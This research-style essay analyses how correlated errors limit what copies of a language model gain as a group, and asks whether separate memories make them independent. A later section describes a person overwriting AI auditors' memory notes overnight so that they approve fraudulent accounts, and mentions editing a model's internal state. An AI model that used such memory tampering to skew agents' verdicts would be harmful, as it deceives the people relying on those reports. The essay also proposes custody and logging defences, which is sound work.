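A memory can change how an agent works without changing what it gets wrong. Chu and colleagues' agents consulted different peers when they had records of past exchanges, but their answers did not detectably improve. Suppose the payments agent and the photo agent both review a change that stores appointment times without a time zone. The payments agent runs every test and writes a long, cautious report, while the photo agent skims the code and approves it in one sentence. Both overlook the missing time zone because no test covers it and the model they share seldom checks for one, so the second review does not help catch the bug.

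### From shared mistakes to an effective number of agents

The error correlation, r, measures how far two agents are wrong on the same items in the same way. For right-or-wrong answers, an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Two agents that each fail on 20 of 100 questions would share about 4 failures by chance. If they share 12, then

r = (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

For numerical estimates, the error is the signed distance from the true value, so two agents that overshoot on the same questions have a positive r.

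Correlation limits what a group gains from averaging. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) splits each agent's error into a part that all agents share and a part of its own. If an agent's error has variance σ² and the shared part makes up a fraction r of it, then for n agents:

variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The agents' own errors partly cancel, so the second term shrinks as the group grows. The shared error is in every answer, so the first term stays. A group of m fully independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of agents:

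m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. It never exceeds 1/r, however large the group. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones.

The formula assumes that all agents have the same error variance and that the group weights them equally. If some pairs are more correlated than others, r is the average over pairs. Variance does not measure error that is the same on every question. If all members guess 10% too high, adding more members like them does not reduce that bias.

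The accuracy of a majority vote is harder to judge than that of an average. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that their ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, but warn that this number does not predict how often a majority vote is right. Adding votes helps if copies give the correct answer 40% of the time and scatter their other answers, but it makes a wrong result more likely if they favour one wrong answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that copies commonly favour one wrong answer.

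Shared errors can be useful when a task needs every judgement to be correct. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, consider two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If both must be correct, the task fails 36% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% when they are fully shared. If one correct judgement is enough, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Shared errors therefore do harm when two reviewers look for the same bug, since only one of them needs to find it.

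### Thirty answers from one model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured r on questions whose answers people can only estimate. The study collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models and recorded errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer of one million when the correct answer is ten thousand has an error of +2.

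On the main set of questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. Thirty such answers are worth

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10

independent ones, and the ceiling of 1/0.906 is also 1.10, to two decimals. Answers from different models correlated at 0.591, which makes thirty of them worth 1.65. The table applies the formula to all three sets of questions.

| Questions | r, same model | Thirty answers worth | r, different models | Thirty answers worth |
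|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (529) | 0.906 | 1.10 | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Science competition (500) | 0.887 | 1.12 | 0.557 | 1.75 |
| Objects in containers (15) | 0.733 | 1.35 | 0.368 | 2.57 |

After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the errors that remained in its answers were almost unrelated to each other, so in that sense the answers were independent. But the average error was often large, and it varied from question to question. If the truth is ten thousand and a model's answers scatter around one million, averaging thirty of them will still give about one million.

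Teams of thirty therefore reduced a single agent's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the agents' answers had scattered around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate brought the answers within a team much closer together but left the average error on each question almost unchanged.

Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which accounts for about 17% of the shared error in the median model. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not identify the cause of the rest. Similar training texts, awkward questions or mistakes in the answer key could all make models err together, though the key had too few suspected mistakes for them to be the main cause.

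These were mostly small models, running without extended reasoning. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar gap among 28 models on yes-or-no tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. The average correlation was 0.84 between repeated answers from one model and about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. These correlations are between estimated scores underlying the yes-or-no answers, so they are not directly comparable with 0.906. By Li and Hai's formula, if each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents would still be wrong about 18% of the time at a correlation of 0.84 and 14% at 0.6.

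Repeated answers to one prompt show how copies answer before they have separate memories. Different memories can make the copies more independent only if they make the copies' average errors on the same question differ.

### What a different persona changes

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) tested whether personas make copies of a model err differently. It had copies of one model play five medical specialists who diagnosed written cases. On Qwen-2.5-32B, errors had a correlation of 0.690 between agents with the same persona and 0.648 between agents with different personas. For a panel of five, that raises the effective number of independent agents from 1.33 to 1.39. On a Gemma model, the correlation fell from 0.667 to 0.644. The Qwen comparison rests on 7 pairs with the same persona and 18 with different ones. The confidence intervals overlap on both models, so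 personas may have made no difference.

The Qwen panel nevertheless found 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for a single agent. Pooling 35 answers from the single agent raised its score only to 53.7%. Only one specialist has to propose a diagnosis for the others to consider it, so a panel can gain from a few unusual suggestions even when most of its errors coincide.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found a less uniform result. Three agents running on GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and relations. The table gives the correlations between the agents' errors on four of the six datasets.

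| Dataset | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Wikipedia claims combined | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Answers to general questions (HaluEval) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Single Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The advocate's and the expert's errors stayed closely coupled on every dataset, with a lowest value of 0.67 on one not shown here. The sceptic's errors diverged from the advocate's on the scientific and single Wikipedia claims, but hardly at all on the combined ones. The combined task probably could not reveal a difference. A combined claim counted as supported only if all four parts were, and the panel accepted fewer than 4% of the supported claims. If all three agents reject nearly everything, they are wrong on the same half of the items, whatever their personas.

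A low correlation also doesn't prove better judgement. A sceptic that wrongly rejects more true claims makes errors that the advocate doesn't, which lowers r. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out the same problem with degraded agents, so they never treat a fall in r alone as a sign of useful diversity. In Ji's panel, two votes out of three decided most cases, so the advocate and the expert could outvote the sceptic when it was right. When Ji tried seven rewritten sets of prompts on 120 test items, 49 were wrong under the original prompts and every rewrite.

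Hossain and colleagues ran each of five models with two styles of prompt. On their main dataset, judges with the same style were no more correlated than judges with different styles (a difference of 0.000, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.014). Judges on the same model were slightly less correlated than judges on different models on that dataset, but more correlated by 0.19 on a second dataset. The effect of sharing a model on the correlation (r) therefore varies by task. Using different providers doesn't guarantee much independence either. Three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average r of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

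Communication between agents can raise their correlation more than a shared prompting method or a shared model does. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a correlation of about 0.35 between pairs of agents and estimated how much different factors raised it. A shared prompting method added 0.01, a shared model added 0.10, and answering in a chain, where each agent reads the earlier answers, added 0.18. The estimate for a shared model is doubtful, because the same analysis attributes almost none of the variation between pairs to sharing a model. Still, copies that read one another's notes may come to share more errors while their personas remain distinct.

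### Why the available evidence matters

Copies also tend to make the same errors when a question gives them little evidence. Beaumaster and Schrater asked models to read the opening of a card game and infer which of two signalling conventions each player used. When the transcript held no evidence about a player, most answers defaulted to the convention that the prompt listed first.

Evidence made the answers more accurate but did not make the remaining errors independent. For players with some evidence, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. All three copies were wrong about the same player 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5's copies shared a larger proportion of their errors. Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number by these joint failures instead of by variance. On that measure, three copies were worth 1.64 independent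 observers for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.11 for Opus 5.5.

The same study also looked at human forecasters. Those who had received the same training did not share more errors than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than members of different teams. The first finding may not carry over to copies of a model, because a full set of weights is much more to share than a short training course. The second suggests that separate information helps reduce shared errors.

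### Errors from a shared source and from a shared model

If the payments agent and the photo agent both rely on an outdated manual, they may make the same mistake because the manual is wrong. If the manual is correct and both misread it in the same way, the mistake comes from the model. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, separates the two:

source = truth + source error

report = source + reading error

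Let S be the variance of the source error, M the variance of the reading error, and g the correlation between two copies' reading errors. For copies that read one source:

r = (S + gM) / (S + M)

Bara had a small model read invented company memos and work out the total revenue, which no memo stated. Each memo's figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount. In a set of memos held out for calibration, S was about 2,519, M about 5,108 and g 0.719. Putting these values into the formula shows how much copies could gain if either kind of shared error were removed.

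| What the copies have in common | r | Ceiling on the effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Source error and reading error | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Reading error only | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Source error only | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Neither | 0 | None |

Private memories could move a group from the first row to the second. If each copy had tried the software itself and noted what happened, an error in the manual would no longer affect all of them. A mistake that the weights produce in every copy would remain, and adding more copies would not raise the group above about two.

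In Bara's experiment, reading errors were apparently less correlated when the copies read different texts, whereas the second row assumes they remain just as correlated. A single reading of one memo had a typical error of about 96, and averaging 32 readings of that memo reduced it only to about 87. Averaging sixteen readings of sixteen separate memos reduced it to 23.5, close to the 24 expected if the errors were unrelated. The model's reading errors evidently depended on the particular memo, so using separate memos removed both kinds of shared error.

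Copies with private memories would usually fall somewhere between these cases. The payments agent and the photo agent have different notes, but they read the same code change. Their errors may have almost no overlap when the answer depends mainly on the notes, but the notes may make no difference when it depends on the code and on what the model learned about time zones in training.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on 375 questions from a prediction market. Three agents running GPT-5.4-mini all saw the same half of the documents about each question, and each saw a different part of the rest. After exchanging their reasoning, they were right 77.9% of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points more often than the best comparison methods. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all three had the same documents. In the paper's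 formula, r falls to zero when agents share no documents. This is too optimistic for copies because the formula has no term for errors that come from the model.

The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts an outside error more often when it matches an answer the model was already likely to give. If two copies each have several wrong notes on different subjects, both may ignore the notes that conflict with their training and follow those that fit it. Their errors would then be more alike than their notes.

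### A test for copies with separate memories

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured r between copies that had built up separate memories. In a related study, *CoMem* (2026), giving a fixed model retrieved experience made its guesses about what might go wrong on mathematics problems more varied. But the study measured differences between texts, which can differ without resting on different evidence. When Bara changed only the wording of agents' explanations, a method that groups reports by similarity counted about 1.4 more groups among four reports, but its count rose by just 0.04 when the true number of sources rose from one to four.

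The persona results are therefore only a proxy for the effect of different memories. A memory can supply a fact that other agents lack, which a persona seldom does, so separate memories might lower r considerably more. But they might also raise it. Nearly all the notes that Liang and colleagues rated were broader than the user's instruction, and if two copies each turn a similar incident into the same mistaken rule, they will share an error that neither had at the start.

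A direct test would measure r before a reset, after it, and again after every copy has received the same memory:

1. Let ten copies work separately until their memories differ, and save each one.
2. Give all ten the same new questions, with known answers and no communication, and measure r.
3. Reset all ten and repeat the questions.
4. Load one copy's saved memory into all ten and repeat them again, then do the same with other copies' memories.

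Each condition should start from fresh sessions, so that no copy remembers the questions. The results might look like these invented ones.

| Condition | r | Ten copies worth | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy with its own memory | 0.70 | 1.37 | 80% |
| After the reset | 0.85 | 1.16 | 78% |
| All copies with the same memory | 0.90 | 1.10 | 80% |

After the reset, the copies are interchangeable, so 0.85 is the correlation between two answers from the model without any memory. If r had also been 0.85 with separate memories, the memories might have changed the copies' habits, but they would not have made their errors more independent. The last condition, in which the copies share a common memory, separates the effect of having a memory from the effect of having different memories. In this example, separate memories lower r and a common memory raises it, perhaps because all ten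 copies now follow the same wrong notes.

The experimenter also has to check that the group's combined answers improve. Confusing notes that made each copy fail on a different random set of questions would lower r but make those answers worse.

It would help to choose some questions related to the notes and some unrelated to them. If the payments agent's notes record an earlier failure with time zones, it may catch the bug that the photo agent misses. On bugs that neither agent's notes mention, r would probably stay close to the level measured after the reset.

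## What independence means when differences can be erased or copied

Suppose separate memories do make two copies err on different questions. Whoever runs the harness could still open their memory files on a Sunday night and make the copies alike again by Monday. It can seem odd to call two agents independent when one person with a text editor can do that. The argument behind this doubt has four steps:

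1. Copies of one model differ only through their inputs and surroundings.
2. Whoever runs the harness can edit those inputs.
3. That person can therefore erase the differences between copies, or copy them from one agent to another, at will.
4. Agents whose differences somebody can erase or copy at will are not independent.

Anyone who wants to call such copies independent has to reject or weaken one of these steps.

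### How well the steps hold up

The weak claim, that copies differ only through their inputs and surroundings, follows from the weights being fixed, but it must also allow for direct edits to a model's internal state. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when it writes later ones. These results normally follow from the weights and the text, but someone with access to the machine can change them. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) did this to Qwen3-32B in a conversation where the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They shifted the results stored for the model's own turns by about 15% and left the text unchanged. When they asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited version always called itself a "language model". This is a preliminary result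 from one conversation, but it shows that two copies can differ even when their weights and text are identical.

The person who runs the harness can edit the inputs only if they have the right permissions, which may differ between companies. They can usually rewrite the persona prompt, the notes and the conversation history. They may have no access to a repository that another team owns, and they can't take back messages an agent has already sent. An operator can also give up access on purpose, for instance by letting an outside firm hold the notes.

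An operator can't always erase or copy differences at will. A deleted habit can return from surviving traces, such as a checklist in the repository, and in the tests by Alisch and colleagues, a transplanted memory moved the recipient only about 60% of the way to its donor. But the argument requires only that the operator can usually erase or copy the differences that matter for a particular verdict, which is often true. For example, an editor who wants an auditor to overlook one supplier may need only a sentence in the auditor's notes.

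This leaves the claim that agents with editable differences are not independent, which depends on what "independent" means.

### Three meanings of independence

People who run several copies of a model may want them to be independent in any of three ways. The first is separate errors, where the copies are wrong on the same questions no more often than chance would produce. The second is separate judgement, where no copy influences another's answer. The third is security from interference, where no third party can change or remove what makes the copies differ.

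Jurors who judge separately can still make related errors. Condorcet proved in 1785 that larger juries are more reliable when they decide between two options by majority vote, provided that every juror is equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and that their errors are unrelated. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that errors are unrelated just because the jurors don't influence each other. A secret ballot prevents influence, but the jurors have still heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and perhaps sat in the same hot room. Copies of a model share these kinds of background conditions, and they also have the same weights.

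Dietrich and List apply this to courtrooms in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the defendant's guilt or innocence is the only shared influence on the jurors' votes. In practice, the votes also depend on the same body of evidence, so misleading evidence misleads the whole jury.

For example, suppose that three copies vote on whether sets of accounts are in order. Four sets in five are straightforward, and each copy judges 95% of them correctly. The fifth contains a trick that the model tends to miss, and each copy is right only 20% of the time. The copies never communicate, and their errors are unrelated within each kind of accounts. Overall, each copy is right 80% of the time:

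0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

A majority vote of three agents with this accuracy and unrelated errors would be correct 89.6% of the time. The three copies' majority vote is correct only 81.5% of the time, because they judge separately but tend to err on the same accounts. Adding many more copies brings the figure back toward 80%, because a large group is nearly always right about the straightforward accounts and nearly always wrong about the tricky ones.

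Influence can also make errors more separate, for instance if one auditor reads the other's draft and then checks only the pages the draft left out. Errors can also be separate in more than one sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four versions of statistical independence, and which one applies depends on how people interact and what evidence they share.

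Editability directly affects only how secure the copies are from interference. Suppose the operator moves two copies' notes, word for word, to a read-only disk. The differences between the notes are now much safer, but the copies read the same words as before, so their errors coincide as often as they did and neither influences the other any more or less. Having editable differences therefore rules out independence almost by definition if "independent" means secure from interference, but it doesn't rule out separate errors or separate judgement.

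### Two auditors and one set of accounts

Two copies of a language model might audit a building firm's accounts, one spending a year on supplier invoices and the other on payroll. The first copy's notes record that a timber supplier bills in round numbers and never attaches delivery slips. The second copy's notes record that a site manager changed his bank account in March. His new account is the one that receives the timber supplier's payments. Each copy has to report whether the accounts are in order.

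In one version, nobody tampers with the notes, although an attempt would succeed. The invoice auditor asks for the missing delivery slips, and the payroll auditor notices the matching account numbers. They judge separately, and their different notes give the firm two chances to discover the fraud. They may still make the same error elsewhere in the accounts. If the firm has written off its machinery over too many years and neither set of notes mentions it, both copies may miss it, because they run on the same model and read the same books.

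In another version, the operator merges the notes before the verdict, so that each auditor reads both sets. Their judgements are no longer separate, because each auditor's conclusion depends partly on the other's work. The merger may be the best way to find this fraud, since the round numbers and the change of account now appear together. But it also spreads mistakes. If the invoice notes wrongly record that the board approved the supplier, both auditors will read the error. A meeting between human auditors has much the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a discussion makes people depend on each other, but doesn't make one person's secret vote affect another's. The auditors' final verdicts could still be separate in this narrower sense if neither read the other's report.

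In the last version, the site manager has a login to the harness. Overnight he replaces both auditors' notes with his own text, which lists the supplier as fully checked and omits the change of account. In the morning both auditors report that the accounts are in order. Security from interference has failed. The auditors haven't influenced each other, but they make the same error because both read the manager's text. If he had instead copied the invoice auditor's notes over the payroll auditor's, separate judgement would have failed too, because the invoice auditor's earlier work would have shaped the payroll auditor's verdict without any message between them.

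### Jurors whom nobody bribed

The main objection to the four-step argument is that it would disqualify people as well. Someone could bribe or threaten almost any juror, but if nobody does, the juror may judge fully independently. Clark and Chalmers (1998) make a similar point about memory in *The extended mind*. A surgeon could tamper with a woman's brain, but that possibility doesn't mean she lacks her current beliefs. Likewise, the auditors whose notes nobody tampered with did form their judgements separately, whatever the operator could have done.

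The objection is right about what happened in that case. But the person who receives the two reports usually doesn't know whether anyone edited the notes, and editing copies' notes is much easier than bribing jurors. Someone bribing twelve jurors has to approach and pay each one and hope that none goes to the judge, whereas a short script can rewrite twelve memory files in a second. A juror also remembers the offer, but a copy with replaced notes may start its next session with no sign that it ever had others. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems could understand their own identity, adds that someone who can reset an agent can try repeatedly. The person can learn from each failed attempt, while the agent remembers none of them.

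The ability to edit all copies at once does the most damage to the value of their agreement. Suppose each auditor is right 80% of the time, whether or not the accounts contain fraud, and their errors are unrelated. A clean report is then four times as likely for honest accounts as for fraudulent ones, so it multiplies the odds of honesty by 4, and n clean reports multiply them by 4ⁿ. Now add a 10% chance that one editor has made every copy give a clean report. The multiplier becomes

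(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1)

The table compares this with bribery, where each auditor has a separate 10% chance of having taken a bribe.

| Clean reports, with none dissenting | No interference | Separate bribes | One editor for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 25 | 5.2 |
| 10 | about 1,000,000 | about 46,000 | 2.0 |

If one editor might have altered the reports, ten clean reports are weaker evidence than one. Ten honest auditors of this accuracy would all approve honest accounts only 11% of the time, so their unanimity is a reason to suspect an edit. Real copies share many of their errors and would agree more often. If they shared all of them, any number of clean reports would count as much as a single one. That value is 4 without interference and 2.9 with the possible editor.

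A single act can mislead a whole human jury too, such as forging a document that every juror reads. Copies differ from jurors here only in degree, but the difference is large enough to matter. The last step of the argument should be weaker. A person who can't rule out an edit should give the copies' agreement less weight, but having editable memories doesn't make the copies dependent.

### Keeping memories and logs in separate hands

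Some edits could be ruled out by having someone other than the harness operator hold the notes. An accounting firm could hold the invoice auditor's notes and a second firm the payroll auditor's. The harness could read the notes and add entries but not change old ones. A third organisation could log a fingerprint of everything each copy read. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Whoever receives the verdicts could then check that the auditors had read the notes that the two firms hold.

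The site manager would now need help from two firms and the log-keeper to make his overnight edit, and any of them might report him. This would make tampering with copies more like bribing jurors. Custody can't do much more than that to prevent tampering.

A fingerprinted log would leave several gaps. The harness still assembles the context, so its operator could leave out the notes or add a line saying that the timber supplier is exempt. To catch this, the fingerprint has to cover the whole context, and somebody has to read that context for omissions and false statements, because a fingerprint can only show that the text is unchanged. A record of text would also miss the kind of edit that Beckmann and Butlin made, which changed the model's answers without changing a word of the text. To detect such an edit, the log-keeper could rerun the model on the recorded text many times and look for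 a pattern, as long as the same version of the model was still available. A provider that runs both copies could also alter both at once by changing the weights.

Custody doesn't prevent false information from entering the records through normal channels. If the manager forges the delivery slips, both auditors will record the false information and both firms will protect it. Custody also slows legitimate corrections. An operator may need to delete an overbroad rule or an employee's private details from an agent's notes. A reasonable compromise would require the operator and the custodian to approve each deletion and the log-keeper to record it.

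Even perfect custody would do nothing about errors that come from the shared weights, which the measured error correlations suggest are common.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a related safeguard for actions instead of memories. They would create a new legal form, the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. The law would recognise a contract or payment by the company only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could pass limited permissions to other agents. If an auditor signed off accounts with this certificate, anyone could trace the approval to the company's registered owners, but the certificate would not show whether the auditor's notes were intact at the time of signing.

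### One model with two sets of notes

So far the auditors have counted as two agents, which not everyone would accept. One view is that a model together with its memory is a distinct agent, and the other is that a single model reads different notes at different times.

The best-known argument for including the memory comes from Clark and Chalmers. Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The two men have different beliefs, and the difference is in their notebooks. Two copies of a model with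 different notes are much like Otto and Twin Otto.

Clark and Chalmers give four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He consults it constantly, can access it easily, accepts its contents automatically, and consciously accepted each entry in the past. Notes that the harness loads in every session nearly have the first two features, while a rarely searched file does not. Automatic acceptance varies between models, since the same kind of note changed some models' behaviour far more than others'. Transplanted notes lack the fourth feature because the recipient never wrote or approved them. Clark and Chalmers consider this last requirement debatable and leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook.

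Their view makes an edit more serious. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. A practical version of this point applies even if an auditing program has no moral standing, because whoever replaced the auditors' notes also changed the auditors. Goyal and Ray take a similar position as engineers, writing that an external store "becomes part of the agent's behavior".

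Gertler, a philosopher who replied to Clark and Chalmers, agrees that the notebook is as much a part of Otto's mind as his standing beliefs, the ones he holds without currently thinking about them. But she concludes that standing beliefs matter less than philosophers have assumed, and that the mind consists only of what is going on in it now. By this reasoning, an auditor's notes are documents rather than part of its mind, and the two audits resemble one accountant's opinions on two folders. However, her argument doesn't show that there is only one auditor, because the two copies process different text while both are running, so even the states she would count are different.

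Beckmann and Butlin consider three places where a language model's mind might be, if it has one. The first is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona, wherever that persona appears. On this view, the two auditors would be one mind if both kept the usual assistant persona. The second is the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the third is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active.

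The argument for treating a single conversation as the entity rests on how much information passes between its parts. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The same model can rebuild almost exactly the same internal states by rereading the transcript on another machine, but not by reading only a summary. On this view, an auditor that starts a fresh session every morning would be a series of short-lived minds, each reading notes left by the one before. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* also ties the entity to the conversation, describing it as a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory.

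*The Artificial Self* lists more options. An AI system could regard itself as one running instance, the weights, a character, all currently running instances, a whole family of models, or the full system with its memory and tools. Asking the system doesn't settle the matter, because whoever writes the prompt can largely choose the answer. In experiments with 13 models, the researchers assigned each model one of these identities in its prompt and asked it to rate the alternatives. The models ranked the assigned identity first in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the identity.

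*This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that ordinary users can feel they recognise Claude's character from its behaviour without knowing whether they are dealing with a model, an instance or a larger system.

None of these views changes how much the firm should trust its audits, because two distinct agents may make the same mistake and one accountant may make different mistakes about two folders. Without deciding how many minds are involved, the firm can investigate whether the auditors' errors coincide, whether the auditors influence each other and who can edit their notes.

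### Which AI approved the accounts

The count matters more when someone has to take the blame. Suppose the operator swaps the two auditors' notes after the invoice auditor has approved a false invoice. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined a similar case, in which a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's consciousness with it. Locke held that the result would be the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions", as quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *personal identity*. If his view is applied to the auditors, the blame for the false invoice moves with the notes to the other auditor.

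Bernard Williams used an exchange of this kind to cast doubt on that conclusion in *The Self and the Future* (1970). Told from the outside, the story seems to be about two people who trade bodies. But according to *Williams on expectations and the self*, a set of course notes, Williams thought fear would still be "the proper reaction" if you learned that someone would torture you tomorrow after replacing your memories with another person's. Ninan (2021) writes in *Williams on the self and the future* that imagining the case from the inside supports the idea that a person stays with the body, while imagining it from the outside supports the idea that a person goes with the mind.

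The bodily view of identity is hard to apply to copies of a model, because their weights are identical and a provider can move them among the same machines. A memory swap leaves each address with the same login rights and the same expectations from colleagues. Memory alone is a poor guide to blame, though. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection by Berkeley and Reid that memory links seem neither sufficient nor necessary for someone to be the same person. If the operator pastes "I approved the March invoices" into ten copies' notes, all ten will have a record of approving them, but none will if a summary drops the line.

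Arbel and colleagues set the philosophy aside and describe two kinds of identification that the law needs. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's action to a human who is responsible for it. "Thick" identification separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change. In their example, nobody can tell the twins Anna and Betty apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are equally happy when either succeeds, punishing one won't deter either, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

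Copies raise difficulties that twins don't. An agent can launch many copies of itself for one job and shut them down before anyone investigates. A developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with a prompt, or the whole conversation so far, and each choice preserves a different part of what caused the agent's behavior. Arbel and colleagues would leave this problem to the companies, on the theory that AI systems that control a company's money will share control only with systems that have the same goals.

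This incentive may not work when memory can be edited, because an agent's goals can change between the act and the penalty. Suppose the site manager replaces the auditors' notes on Monday night, both auditors approve the accounts on Tuesday, and he restores the old notes on Wednesday. The auditors then have no record of the approval and would probably refuse to give it again, so penalising them would deter nobody. An investigation would need to identify the manager, and the evidence against him would be in the logs, which is a good reason to keep them where he can't access them.
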